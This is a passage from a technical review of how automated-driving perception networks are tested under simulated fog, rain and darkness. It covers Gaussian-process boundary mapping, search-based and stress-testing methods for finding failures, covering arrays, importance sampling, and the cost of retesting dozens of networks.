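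The paper gives an example for YOLO11s with 81 configurations of fog and low light. After seven measurements, the model predicts an F1 of 0.658 for YOLO11s at fog 0.5 and low light 0.875, with a standard deviation of 0.078. The predicted probability of passing is 0.54, so a pass and a fail are almost equally likely. Testing this configuration should lower $U$ by 1.53, more than any other candidate. Of that drop, 0.25 comes from the configuration itself and 1.28 from what the result would reveal about the other 73 unmeasured configurations. When tested, the configuration narrowly fails with an F1 of 0.643.

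Seven queries later, ALONSO tests fog 0.375 at the same low-light level. It selects this point over a more uncertain candidate because testing that candidate would reduce uncertainty less across the rest of the grid. The measured score is 0.668, which is a pass. Linear interpolation between the two results puts the boundary at fog 0.465, or about 108 m of visibility in the paper's fog equation.

After each test, the software counts the unmeasured configurations whose 90% interval includes 0.65. The search stops when that count is at most 10% of the grid three times in a row. On a grid of 729 configurations, the search can therefore end with up to 72 that are not yet clearly acceptable or unacceptable.

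### 69 tests instead of 729

Li and colleagues also measured every grid completely, so they could check every verdict. Nineteen of the three-factor grids had both passing and failing configurations. They ran ALONSO on each of these from ten different random starts, and it stopped after an average of 69.3 of the 729 tests. The target was to misclassify at most 5% of the true failures and at most 5% of the true passes. ALONSO had met both limits when it stopped in 188 of the 190 runs.

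They compared this with other rules for choosing tests, all using the same Gaussian process. Petrov, Fang and colleagues (2022) developed one of these rules for driving simulations, in *HiddenGems*. It alternates between testing near the predicted boundary and testing far from earlier measurements. The straddle rule favours configurations close to the threshold relative to their uncertainty, and expected feasibility uses a different formula to do something similar. Contour tracing finds one point on the boundary, then follows the boundary from cell to cell. Runs that hadn't stopped after 128 tests count as 128.

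| Rule for choosing tests | Average number of tests | Runs that stopped with both targets met (of 190) |
|---|---|---|
| ALONSO | 69.3 | 188 |
| Expected feasibility | 68.2 | 174 |
| HiddenGems (as its text describes it) | 77.6 | 181 |
| Straddle | 82.2 | 154 |
| Largest uncertainty | 104.1 | 115 |
| Nested grid | 106.0 | 160 |
| Random | 111.7 | 44 |
| Contour tracing | 122.5 | 4 |

The first four rules take the requirement into account and need far fewer tests than random sampling or a grid. The differences among the best three are small, and the 190 runs come from only 19 grids, so it's not clear that ALONSO would still come first on other data. With a fixed number of tests, ALONSO and HiddenGems disagreed on only 11 of 9,120 verdicts for configurations between the grid levels. ALONSO was right on seven of these and HiddenGems on four.

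According to Li and colleagues, the rule described in the text of the HiddenGems paper increasingly favours the boundary as testing continues, but the inequality in the paper's printed algorithm does the opposite. They tried both versions, and the algorithm's version took 91 tests on average and met the targets in only 153 runs.

Contour tracing does badly because a surface is much harder to follow than a line. It reached the error targets in every run with one factor, but with three it spent most of its tests measuring the remaining corners of whichever cell it was in. *Efficient Exploration of Autonomous Driving System Safety Boundaries* applies contour tracing to collisions in driving simulations with two parameters, where it makes more sense.

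Much of the success is due to the Gaussian process itself. When tests were chosen at random, classifying each unmeasured configuration the same as its nearest measured neighbour was wrong in 8.8% of cases. Fitting a Gaussian process to the same measurements reduced the error rate to 3.3%, and also using ALONSO to choose the tests reduced it to under 0.2%.

ALONSO's savings depend heavily on the number of factors. With one factor, it needed 5.5 of the nine possible tests to reach the target, so it is hardly worth using in that case. With two factors, it needed about 18 of 81.

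Concentrating tests on one threshold is also a disadvantage if the requirement later changes. In 2025, Wang, Liu and Li published a method that uses a Gaussian process to reconstruct a detector's whole performance surface across different levels of brightness and contrast. This takes more tests than checking a single threshold, but it is probably the better choice for a tester who may later raise the requirement from 0.65 to 0.75.

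### What the tests cost

Each query runs the detector on the whole image set, so ALONSO's 69.3 queries come to about 518,000 inferences per detector, compared with 5.45 million for the full grid. At 100 images per second, ALONSO takes just under an hour and a half and the full grid takes 15 hours. For one small detector, many engineers would leave the full grid running overnight. The tenfold saving matters more when the detector is slow, when each edited image takes a long time to make, or when the test has to be repeated for every software update.

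Running all 729 configurations on a random tenth of the images would save about as much computation as running ALONSO on the full set. The margin of error for each score would be about three times wider, which hardly matters for a configuration that scores 0.30 or 0.78 but makes the verdict unreliable near 0.65. Combining the two methods, which Li and colleagues don't try, would probably be best, with a few hundred images for the clear cases and the full set only near the boundary.

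Even the full set leaves some doubt about close pass/fail results. YOLO11s failed by only 0.007 in the worked example, and it could easily pass on another 7,481 images from other streets. ALONSO's intervals describe how well the fitted surface matches the results for this set of images, but they don't include the uncertainty from choosing these images rather than others.

### Every detector needs its own map

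At a fog level of 0.5 and a low-light level of 1, YOLO11s scores 0.643, Faster R-CNN 0.663 and RT-DETR-L 0.667. Only YOLO11s, the best of the three in clear weather, fails the requirement. Across the study's 4,201 distinct configurations, however, YOLO11s meets the requirement in 72%, Faster R-CNN in 54% and RT-DETR-L in 12%.

In 2,626 of the 4,201 configurations (63%), at least one of the three detectors passes and at least one fails. This number depends heavily on the requirement, since RT-DETR-L starts only 0.049 above it and soon falls below it. YOLO11s and Faster R-CNN have different results in 797 configurations, and YOLO11s passes in all but 28 of those.

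Using one detector's map for another led to the wrong decision 34.5% of the time, compared with 0.95% for a map made from tests of the detector itself. Both used tests on a nested grid, so the comparison doesn't depend on how ALONSO selects tests. Li and colleagues then fitted one common surface and shifted it up or down for each detector. With the same amount of testing, this still led to the wrong decision 12.3% of the time, so the maps differ in shape as well as height. A manufacturer who replaces or retrains a detector should therefore expect to map it again.

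Pettersen and Zhu ranked Faster R-CNN far ahead of YOLO11s, the opposite of the order here. They used different images and weather effects, but the difference in measures probably also contributes. Their measure gives a high score to a detector whose best detection stays unchanged, while F1 takes into account every vehicle and every false box. Both can be called robustness, but only F1 is close to what a safety requirement would specify.

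### From a thousand streets to one

A map for 7,481 images shows average performance, but an engineer might want to know whether the detector will meet the requirement on a particular stretch of road. Li and colleagues tried to predict this from a clear image. A pretrained vision network, DINOv2, turns the image into a list of numbers that describe its content. A second network uses this list and the detector's identity to predict F1 for all 729 combinations of fog, low light and rain. The method then adjusts the prediction using measured results from similar-looking images on the same drive.

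Without any test on the new image, 77.76% of the method's verdicts were correct, compared with 66.00% from giving every image the average map of its drive. Four tests on the new image, one in clear weather and three in mixed weather, raised the accuracy to 81.95%. Even then, the method passed 16% of the configurations that actually failed, which is far too many for deciding where a car may drive. The tests also need correct labels for the vehicles in the image, so a car could not run them on the road.

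The 77.76% probably overstates what the method can do on a new street. The researchers held out random images from each drive, so the reference images often included video frames taken moments before or after the held-out ones. When they held out a continuous stretch of a drive instead, copying the map of the most similar reference image gave the wrong verdict 38.7% of the time, slightly worse than using the drive average (37.8%). They report this check only for the copying method, but it suggests much of the benefit comes from nearly identical frames.

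Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because F1 on a single image is very unstable. In the street scene with four vehicles, the detector fails the requirement at fog 0.25 and low light 0.25, but in the next frame it finds a second vehicle and passes again. At this setting, the result switched between pass and fail in 17% of all pairs of consecutive frames. A requirement that pools many frames over a short stretch of road would be more useful than one for single images.

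### Boundaries for whole driving manoeuvres

Researchers used Gaussian processes to map driving behaviour before they applied them to weather. *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019) used a Gaussian process to separate safe from unsafe driving scenarios. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) divided a system's parameters into safe, unsafe and unknown regions, with a guaranteed probability that the labels are right. Petrov and colleagues mapped when a simulated car would collide with a jaywalker, leave its lane or brake too hard, using a sixth of the simulations a regular sweep would take.

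GUARD, which Tu and colleagues presented in 2023, is the most relevant of these methods for perception tests with more than three factors. It tests a motion planner in ten scenarios, such as another vehicle cutting in, with five continuous parameters each. The planner passes if it keeps at least 1 m away from other road users. GUARD chooses its tests with the straddle rule and afterwards labels a point as pass or fail only if the model gives that verdict a probability of at least 70%. Everything else stays unknown. With 1,000 tests per scenario, the results were:

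| Method | Space with a verdict | True failures found | Predicted passes that were failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 88% | 25% | 19% |
| 2-way covering | 92% | 24% | 18% |
| 3-way covering | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| HiddenGems | 73% | 15% | 16% |
| GUARD | 94% | 59% | 6% |

GUARD is clearly the best, but it still missed 41% of the failures. Five parameters are evidently much harder than the three in ALONSO's tests.

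The comparison is unfair to some of the other methods. Covering arrays are not meant for predicting the results of untested points, and using them this way required assuming that two tests give the same result if they share two or three values. The 3-way version also used 12 levels per parameter, which takes at least 1,728 tests for full coverage, so 1,000 could not be enough. HiddenGems had only six levels per parameter because its running time rises steeply with more levels. When Li and colleagues tested the HiddenGems rule and the straddle rule on the same grid with the same Gaussian process, HiddenGems did better, so its poor result here is probably due mostly to the coarse levels.

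The method is also useful for comparing software versions. Tu and colleagues mapped a planner and a more aggressive variant. The original failed in 18.5% of the space and the variant in 24.0%. Overlaying the maps let them identify the situations that only the variant failed. The same comparison would work for a detector before and after retraining.

### What happens with a dozen factors

ALONSO has only mapped up to three factors at a time, and in its current form it can't be extended to twelve. Twelve factors with nine levels each have 282 billion configurations, and the software would have to update its prediction for every one of them after each test. ALONSO also measures all the corners before it starts choosing which configurations to test, and with twelve factors that would take 4,096 tests.

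GUARD shows that a Gaussian process can work without a grid, but each measurement is informative only about nearby conditions. With ALONSO's length scale, the correlation between two points is at least 0.58 if they are within 0.25 of each other. With three factors, a sphere of that radius fills about 6.5% of the space, so a few dozen measurements can in principle cover it. With twelve factors, the sphere fills less than a ten-millionth of the space, and covering the space would take more than 12 million measurements.

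This calculation assumes that all twelve factors matter equally. Kang and Xu (2025), in *Optimal Kernel Learning for Gaussian Process Models with High-Dimensional Input*, note that Gaussian processes often become inaccurate with too many inputs, but that only a few of them may have much influence. GUARD makes some use of this by learning a separate length scale for each parameter. If dirt on the lens hardly affects the score, its length scale becomes very long, and a test with one level of dirt is informative about all the others. Using a single common kernel instead lowered the share of failures found from 59% to 52% in one of the GUARD paper's comparisons and to 37% in another.

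Another option is to map the factors three at a time. Twelve factors form 220 triples, and at 69 tests each, one detector would need about 114 million inferences, or 13 days at 100 images per second. This is feasible with a few computers. It would leave out every configuration with four or more disturbances, though those should be rare on real roads. Screening out unimportant factors first, then mapping the triples of those that remain, seems the most practical plan for now.

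### Small pockets and real fog

In each of the two runs that missed the error targets, ALONSO overlooked one failing configuration for Faster R-CNN, out of six in one grid and thirteen in the other. The stopping rule can't prevent this because it counts uncertain verdicts, and the model will confidently predict a pass for a failing configuration if all its neighbours score well. ALONSO would find the failure in the running example, where the detector fails only with fog, rain and low light all at 1, because it measures every corner of the grid first. It could miss a similar isolated failure in the middle of the grid.

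A map that meets the targets can also wrongly pass many dangerous configurations. In one run with RT-DETR-L, 544 of the 729 configurations were failures, so the 5% limit would have allowed the map to pass 27 of them, although it had passed six when the run stopped. A tester most concerned about wrongly approved configurations should require a higher probability, such as 99%, before accepting a pass, and treat everything else as outside the boundary.

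All the weather in ALONSO's maps is artificial, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the boundaries hold in natural weather on a new route. Checking this is difficult because few suitable recordings exist. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a set of real images for such tests, has only 101 images. Even if someone measured the visibility in each one, dividing them among ten fog densities would leave about ten images per density, and fewer still if they were also divided by rain or darkness.

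A car also has to estimate where current conditions fall on the map. If the boundary lies at 108 m of visibility when it is nearly dark, the car has to estimate both the visibility and the light. Some researchers instead train a monitor to predict failures directly. ODCNet, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, predicts failures from the operating conditions and uses a Gaussian process to correct its errors. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its operational design domain. An early warning gives the car time to slow down or stop before the detector becomes unreliable.

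## Searching for combinations that cause failures

A boundary map classifies every configuration as a pass or a fail, which becomes impractical when there are many factors. A search looks only for some configurations in which the network fails badly. This suits a tester who wants to know how badly the network can fail, but the failures found can't be used to estimate how often it fails on the road.

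### Propose, measure, make it worse

A search is an optimisation loop. The software generates a configuration, runs the network on it and calculates how close the result is to a failure. It then uses the results so far to generate a configuration that should produce a worse result, and continues until the test budget runs out.

Suppose a vehicle detector has an F1 of 0.80 at fog 0.3, rain 0.2 and low light 0.3. F1 falls to 0.78 if fog increases by 0.1, to 0.79 if rain does, and to 0.71 if low light does. A greedy search moves to the darker configuration and then tries its neighbours. It stops when no neighbour has a lower F1, which can happen far from the worst configuration, so most methods add randomness or restart elsewhere.

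The objective, the quantity that guides the search, should change gradually. Pass or fail is a poor objective because a good detector passes almost everywhere, so the results don't indicate where to search next.

The search also needs a realism constraint, or it will soon produce an image so dark or foggy that nobody could see a car in it. The tester can limit the range of each factor, reward images that still resemble the originals, or reward disturbances that are likely to occur.

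### TESTNAV's two objectives

*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) adds realism as a second search objective. The tool comes from the group that developed TestifAI and searches a similar grid, with four disturbances at six levels each, or 1,296 configurations. Its two objectives are degradation, the drop in the network's performance compared with clean inputs, and fidelity, how closely the disturbed inputs resemble the originals.

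Suppose configuration A lowers accuracy by 0.30 at a fidelity of 0.80, and B lowers it by 0.25 at a fidelity of 0.70. A dominates B because it lowers accuracy more with a milder disturbance. Configuration C lowers accuracy by 0.50, but at a fidelity of 0.60, so neither A nor C dominates the other. The Pareto front is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates, in this case A and C.

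TESTNAV searches for this front with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm from 2002. It starts with 110 random configurations, mixes the levels of pairs of them, changes some levels at random and tests the results. It then keeps 110 of the old and new configurations, starting with those that no other configuration dominates. Among equally ranked configurations, it keeps those with few others nearby on the trade-off curve, so that the search doesn't concentrate on one part of the curve.

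Each search could make up to 6,480 proposals, five times the size of the grid. Repeated proposals count towards that limit but need no new computation. The limit is too high to show what the tool can do with a few tests, so a more useful measure is the number of different configurations it tested before finding the whole front. This was about 460 to 1,160 configurations, or between 36% and 89% of the grid. At the upper end, a tester might as well run the full grid. Without the full grid, the tester also can't know when the front is complete.

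The experiments used photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, pairs of questions, and two sets of programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP), but no driving data. Each dataset has two fidelity measures. For images, SSIM compares each disturbed image with its original, while KID compares the whole set of disturbed images with the whole set of originals. The scores below are the share of the front found, averaged over the course of the search. Finding the front sooner gives a higher score, and a random order gives about 0.5. The greedy search and the simpler genetic algorithm use the lower of the two objectives as a single objective.

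| Data and fidelity measure | Size of front | TESTNAV | Greedy | Genetic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, SSIM | 27 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Photographs, KID | 27 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Question pairs, chrF | 13 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Question pairs, BERT-F1 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 20 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 17 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
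| MBPP, chrF | 24 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 30 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

TESTNAV is clearly best on photographs, the data closest to driving, but it is best in only three of the eight comparisons. Arif and colleagues explain that it helps when the front is broad, but that doesn't fit the last row very well, where the front is largest and the greedy search does best. They also chose TESTNAV's settings by trying 64 combinations on these same benchmarks, which a tester without the full grid could not do.

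Searching for degradation alone scored between 0.19 and 0.38, worse than a random order, because it leads directly to badly damaged inputs. Searching for fidelity alone, which does not use the network's errors, scored between 0.61 and 0.77. TESTNAV's best score is 0.73, so the fidelity-only search did better in at least one comparison.

For driving, similarity to the original is a doubtful measure of realism. A street at night looks very different from the same street at noon, but both are realistic. The Pareto front can also leave out failures that a safety engineer needs to know about. If a foggy night lowers accuracy by 0.50 at a fidelity of 0.60, and sensor noise lowers it by 0.55 at 0.65, the foggy night is excluded from the front even though it is a separate weakness.

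### Worst cases for six cameras

A bird's-eye-view detector combines the images from cameras around the car into one map of objects seen from above. In *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched for colour shifts, motion blur and geometric changes that make such detectors fail. The search needs only the detector's output, so it works on any model. Each of the six cameras has its own settings, so the search has to choose 18 numbers for colour shifts and 24 for geometric changes, which scale and shift the images.

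The search needed an objective other than mAP. In the nuScenes dataset, a predicted object counts as a match if its centre is close enough to the true one. With a limit of 2 m, a prediction whose error grows from 0.3 m to 1.9 m still matches, so mAP may not change even though the detector is close to failing. The replacement objective adds up the distance from each true object to the nearest prediction of the same class, capping each distance at the matching limit.

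Their algorithm, SimpleDIRECT, divides the space of settings into boxes and tests the centre of each. It then cuts the most promising boxes into thirds, favouring those where the objective is high or changes steeply. For one version of the detector PETR, which matched 38.4 objects per frame on clean images, the comparison came out as follows. Lower numbers mean a more successful search:

| Method | Colour | Scale and shift | Motion blur |
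|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at maximum strength | 23.4–28.8 | 19.2–21.4 | 36.0–36.2 |
| Random search | 24.4 | 19.6 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 19.8 | 15.6 | 23.2 |
| SimpleDIRECT | 23.2 | 14.4 | 21.4 |

A fixed blur barely affects the detector, but the right combination of blur directions makes it miss almost half the objects. Most of this increase comes from trying many settings, since random search with the same 2,000 tries causes almost as many misses. These numbers are averages over just five frames.

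Wang and colleagues then ran up to 2,500 queries per search on ten detectors. PolarFormer was the most robust. BEVDet's mAP fell from 0.300 to zero under all three kinds of change, although it had resisted ordinary corruptions well in earlier work. They suspect that the cause is how its training images were augmented. A fault in the test could also produce an exact zero under such different disturbances, so the result needs an independent check.

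The limits on the disturbances are loose. The colour search can shift the hue by up to 54°, which turns red almost yellow, and the shift can differ between cameras. The search also finds a new worst case for every frame, whereas a camera with a colour fault usually keeps the same fault for the whole drive. A second experiment came closer to a lasting fault by searching only 300 of the 6,019 nuScenes validation frames and reusing each result on the next 19. For a small version of the detector BEVFormer that also uses earlier frames, scaling and shifting lowered mAP from 0.370 to 0.181. The most damaging of five random attempts on every frame lowered it to 0.258.

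With image-editing networks, researchers can search through changes they can describe in words. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) start with a broad change, such as a different vehicle in front, and then explore the details that seem to cause failures. One requirement is that the car must not accelerate when a vehicle is within 10 m ahead in its lane. The network they tested violated this requirement in 39.7% of images edited to make the vehicle green, and in 10.5% of those edited to make it a truck.

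For a rule against steering left out of the leftmost lane, Mozumder and colleagues found a failure rate of 29.1% with new lighting, 26.7% with a changed traffic-light pole, and 51.3% with both. They conclude that combining changes amplifies the system's weakness, but the rate would be 48% if the two changes caused failures independently, so there is little sign of an interaction. Green trucks caused fewer failures than green vehicles in general (25.5%). An automatic check found that 91% of the edited driving images still met the rule's precondition, such as having a vehicle ahead, so some apparent failures may come from bad edits.

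### A covering array first, then annealing

Search works well for continuous factors, where a small step usually has a small effect. It works less well for factors with no natural order, such as car colour. An early solution was to use a covering array for those factors. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) simulated a car driving between parked vehicles while a pedestrian crossed and turned back. A neural network detected objects in the camera images, and a simple controller braked or steered away.

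The scenario has 13 discrete factors, including fog and the colours and models of five cars, and three continuous ones, including the pedestrian's speed. Dividing the continuous factors into four levels each gives 31 billion configurations. A covering array with 47 tests includes all 2,562 pairs of values. The method runs these 47 tests and picks the one closest to the target. It keeps that test's discrete values and searches the three continuous factors with simulated annealing, which changes the values in small steps and accepts every improvement. Early on, it also accepts some steps that move further from the target, so that it doesn't get stuck at a local optimum. After 50 simulations it moves on to the next-best test from the array, until it has used 200 simulations in total.

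Because the simple controller crashed easily, Tuncali and colleagues looked for harder cases at the edge of failure, where the car barely hits or barely misses something. Averaged over 20 trials, the covering array followed by annealing came closest to this edge, the array followed by random values came second, and purely random tests came last. They didn't try 47 random tests followed by annealing, so the experiment doesn't show whether the covering array was a better starting set than random tests. The annealing also never changes the discrete values, so it can't find a failure that needs three particular colours unless one of the few rows it starts from already contains them.

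Later work kept the two stages but changed the second. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method that uses combinatorial tests to choose an interval for each factor. The method then draws exact values from these intervals, often according to their real-world probabilities, and groups similar hazardous scenarios so that one scenario can represent each group.

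### Failures that are likely to happen

Adaptive stress testing, first used for aircraft collision avoidance, looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a lidar perception system with a detector, a tracker and a network that predicts where other vehicles will go. The search receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward at each time step, and a large penalty if the sequence ends without a failure. The most probable sequence that causes a failure therefore has the highest total reward, so the search favors realistic disturbances.

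In a small demonstration, every lidar point on one vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing. A point was nine times as likely to stay as to disappear, so each missing point made a sequence nine times less probable. The search found a failure with 15 missing points in a single lidar sweep. The detector's estimate of the vehicle's heading flipped by almost 180°, and the prediction network then predicted that the vehicle would drive the opposite way. ISO, an attack that removes the points a detector relies on most, removed 112 points, which is about 10⁹² times less probable than the failure the search found.

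They then added simulated rain to 123 clear nuScenes scenes. A failure meant that the tracker lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 m, or that the predicted position was more than 15 m off. With rain of 20 to 40 mm/h, the search caused a failure in 51% of the scenes, compared with 25% for random search with the same number of tries. With rain of 5 to 15 mm/h, the rates were 32% and 22%. ISO reached 69%, but it removed about 8% of the points on the affected vehicle, far more than the rain did.

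All of these failures were in tracking. The stack lost track of the vehicle before it could make a bad prediction, which a test of the detector alone would not have shown. The search took about 90 minutes per scene on a desktop computer, or roughly 185 hours for all 123 scenes. Delecki and colleagues treat disturbances at successive time steps as independent. That is reasonable for single raindrops, but not for spray from a lorry, which affects many sweeps in a row.

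Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to commercial software in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested the planner of an automated truck while a simulated vehicle cut in ahead of it. They added random errors to the other vehicle's position as received by the planner, rather than running a perception network. At a distance of 50 m, the error along the road had a standard deviation of 2 m.

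Researchers have compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling, which *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced. Diffusion-based sampling runs random error sequences, keeps those that came closest to a collision, trains a generative network on them and draws new sequences from it. After several rounds, the network should produce many different kinds of failure instead of one worst case.

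Ordinary random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and diffusion sampling in 3% of 300. Diffusion sampling found failures that were much more probable and more varied, while adaptive stress testing tends to repeat one pattern. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a related problem with the cross-entropy method, another common search method. In one traffic scenario, the cross-entropy method produced far too many failures of a rare type and too few of others.

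### Search against covering arrays at equal cost

Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, tested two automatic emergency brakes in simulated traffic with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians. The factors were mainly speeds and positions, and did not include weather. A pairwise covering array took 978 tests, so they gave the genetic search and random testing about as many. The genetic search used the shortest time to collision in each test as its objective. They ran it six times with 40 scenarios over five generations, and repeated this set of six runs ten times. They also generated ten sets of random tests and one 3-way array with 21,418 tests.

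They distinguished five types of crash: one with the vehicle in front, and a front or side collision with either pedestrian. Averaged over the repetitions, the published counts give these results:

| Method | Brake 1: tests with a crash | Crash types found | Brake 2: tests with a crash | Crash types found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 20% | 3.3 | 42% | 3.4 |
| Random | 4% | 2.8 | 3% | 3.1 |
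| Pairwise array | 4% | 4 | 8% | 5 |
| 3-way array | 9% | 5 | 9% | 5 |

The search found five to twelve times as many crashes as random testing, but most were of the same few types. Once it had found an easy way to hit the first pedestrian, it kept producing variations of that crash. The pairwise array found few crashes with brake 1 but more types of crash, because it must cover every pair of values, whether or not the pair looks dangerous. It also covered 42% of all triples of values, compared with about 30% for the search.

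Klück and colleagues therefore call the methods complementary, which seems right. An array is better for finding which kinds of failure exist, and a search for collecting many examples of one kind. However, the evidence for the pairwise array is weaker than it looks because only one such array was used. Only one of its tests produced a front collision with the second pedestrian for brake 2, and another array of the same size might have missed it. For brake 1, the pairwise array missed the collision with the vehicle in front, which occurred in only 2 of the 21,418 tests in the 3-way array.

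### Why the number of failures is not a failure rate

For the truck planner, the three methods produced collisions in 0%, 3% and 95% of runs, although the software and the traffic scenario were the same. Only the random runs followed the assumed error distribution. None of them ended in a collision, so by the rule of three the collision rate under that distribution is below about 0.15%. The other two percentages measure how well the search found collisions. Results can also differ between covering arrays and random tests. For brake 2, front collisions with the second pedestrian occurred in 1.3% of the 3-way tests but in none of the 9,780 random tests.

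A search that finds no failures doesn't show that a system is safe. Its tests depend on each other, so the rule of three does not apply. The search may also have missed failures because its settings were poor. When Warner and colleagues changed the learning rate of their adaptive stress test from 0.0003 to 0.001, the share of runs with a collision fell from 96% to 3%. Some failures are hard to find with any settings because the scores around them don't vary. If a detector scores 0.93 everywhere except in one small pocket, the scores outside the pocket don't show which direction leads to it, and a search is no better than guessing.

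Importance weighting can turn a biased sample into an estimate of the real failure rate, provided the tester knows how likely each case was to enter the sample. A genetic search doesn't provide that probability, because each proposal depends on all the earlier ones. The tester can instead use the failures it found to design a new sampling distribution, draw fresh cases from it and weight those. This can take far fewer runs than plain sampling. In a car-following example from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), the true failure probability is 0.00845. Plain sampling would need about 11,700 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of that value, while the weighted estimate quickly approached the true probability.

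*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the new distribution has to include every region where failures occur. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) notes that the estimate becomes biased if the sampling misses some kinds of failure. Suppose a detector fails half the time in dark fog, which makes up 0.4% of driving, always in low sun on a wet road, which makes up 0.1%, and never elsewhere. Its true failure rate is 0.3%. If the search finds only the dark fog and the tester draws 1,000 cases from it, the weighted estimate will be 0.20%, with a margin of about ±0.01 percentage points. Despite this narrow margin, the estimate misses a third of the failures.

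Drawing half of the cases from normal driving removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. There is a 61% chance that none of those 500 cases has low sun on a wet road, and a single such case would raise the estimate from about 0.2% to 0.4%. Calculating the weights also requires knowing how common each condition is. In the truck study, the error distribution is an upper limit taken from a safety requirement, so even a correctly weighted result would not be the collision rate with the truck's actual sensors.

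## Testing many networks and their fusion

Most of the tests so far measured one network at a time. A car can run dozens of them, and its safety also depends on whether they fail in the same situations. Testing 40 networks instead of one takes more computing but hardly any more test images. Combining the 40 scores into a judgement of the whole stack is much harder than running the tests.

### From 48 networks to one model

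Robotics and Automation News (2018) described four of the networks in NVIDIA's driving software. DriveNet detects obstacles, OpenRoadNet finds drivable space, LaneNet finds lane edges and PilotNet finds drivable paths. They run at the same time, and their tasks can overlap to provide redundancy. According to NVIDIA's slides (2019), every network has to handle thousands of conditions and locations. The company doesn't give a total number of networks, and its *How Do Self-Driving Cars Make Decisions?* explains that there is no set number and that the list keeps growing.

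According to Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, a full build of its self-driving software involves 48 networks, which take 70,000 GPU hours to train and together produce 1,000 different outputs at each time step. The page is undated, but the figures are old. InsideEVs' *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Discusses Autopilot, Full Self-Driving, PyTorch* reports the same ones from a talk by Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work until 2022.

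Even then, some tasks shared a network. In the "hydranets" Karpathy described, one large shared network, the backbone, processes the input and several smaller heads each do one task. The next step is a single model for most of the driving. NVIDIA's safety report calls the older design with many perception networks AV 1.0. In AV 2.0, large unified models handle several parts of the stack, from perception to control. These statements show a clear direction, but not how many cars had switched by 2026. A tester may therefore have to test anything from dozens of separate networks to a single one.

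A shared backbone reduces the compute needed for component tests, because it runs once for all the heads. However, fog that disturbs the shared features can make the vehicle, lane and sign outputs fail together. Sharing a backbone doesn't reduce the work of scoring, because each output may need its own labels and pass mark, and Tesla's 1,000 outputs average about 21 per network.

A unified model may still output objects and lanes, which testers can score as before. But a good score for these outputs doesn't prove that the model uses them to plan a path. If the model has no such outputs, testers can score only the path or the driving itself.

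### What 40 networks cost

Take 40 separate camera networks and the 9,216 configurations of the Bosch pedestrian example. With 139 cases per configuration, the test comes to:

| | One network | 40 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed images | 1.28 million | 1.28 million |
| Inferences | 1.28 million | 51 million |
| Time at 100 images per second | 3.6 hours | 5.9 days |
| Pass or fail verdicts | 9,216 | 368,640 |

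The images are the expensive part, and the tester makes them only once. At 1 MB each, they take up about 1.3 TB.

The networks can share some labels. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that, at German wages in 2019, labelling an image costs between €0.775 for five minutes of drawing boxes and €22.50 for 90 minutes of marking every pixel. If the test reuses 1,000 scenes, one type of label costs between €775 and €22,500. If all 40 networks needed different labels, which is unlikely, the total would be between €31,000 and €900,000. The largest saving comes from reusing labels when a disturbance doesn't change them. Labelling all 1.28 million disturbed images separately would cost about €1 million for boxes alone.

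Sharing test conditions between networks is harder when they use different sensors. A lidar network needs point clouds with the same fog as the camera images, and a tracker needs whole sequences. The open-source toolkit by Possenti and colleagues helps with both. It can simulate 41 camera, 27 lidar and 26 radar faults at four severity levels and apply them in bursts of consecutive frames. The tester still has to check that a given fog level represents the same visibility for each sensor.

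Testing more networks also produces more false alarms. In the earlier example, a good network fell short in about 93 of the 9,216 configurations by chance, so 40 such networks would produce about 3,700 false alarms. The time engineers need to investigate them would limit testing long before computing capacity did.

### Retesting after an update

Repeating the full test after each weekly update would take one computer 308 days a year. If an update changes only one network, retesting that network takes 3.6 hours. But the tracker and the fusion software also need retesting, because a retrained detector can make different errors even if its average score improves. If an update changes a shared backbone, every head needs retesting.

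Tesla describes using clips from its cars in large suites of test cases to prevent regressions, meaning failures in situations that the previous version handled. A smaller test is usually enough to catch these, and the old and new versions should run on the same cases. The 21 pairwise tests from the Bosch example, with 200 scenes each, require 4,200 inferences per network. Testing all 40 networks would take 28 minutes. The full test can then wait until a version is about to go into cars, but it can't be skipped, because each detector has its own capability boundary.

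### 256 simulated emergency stops

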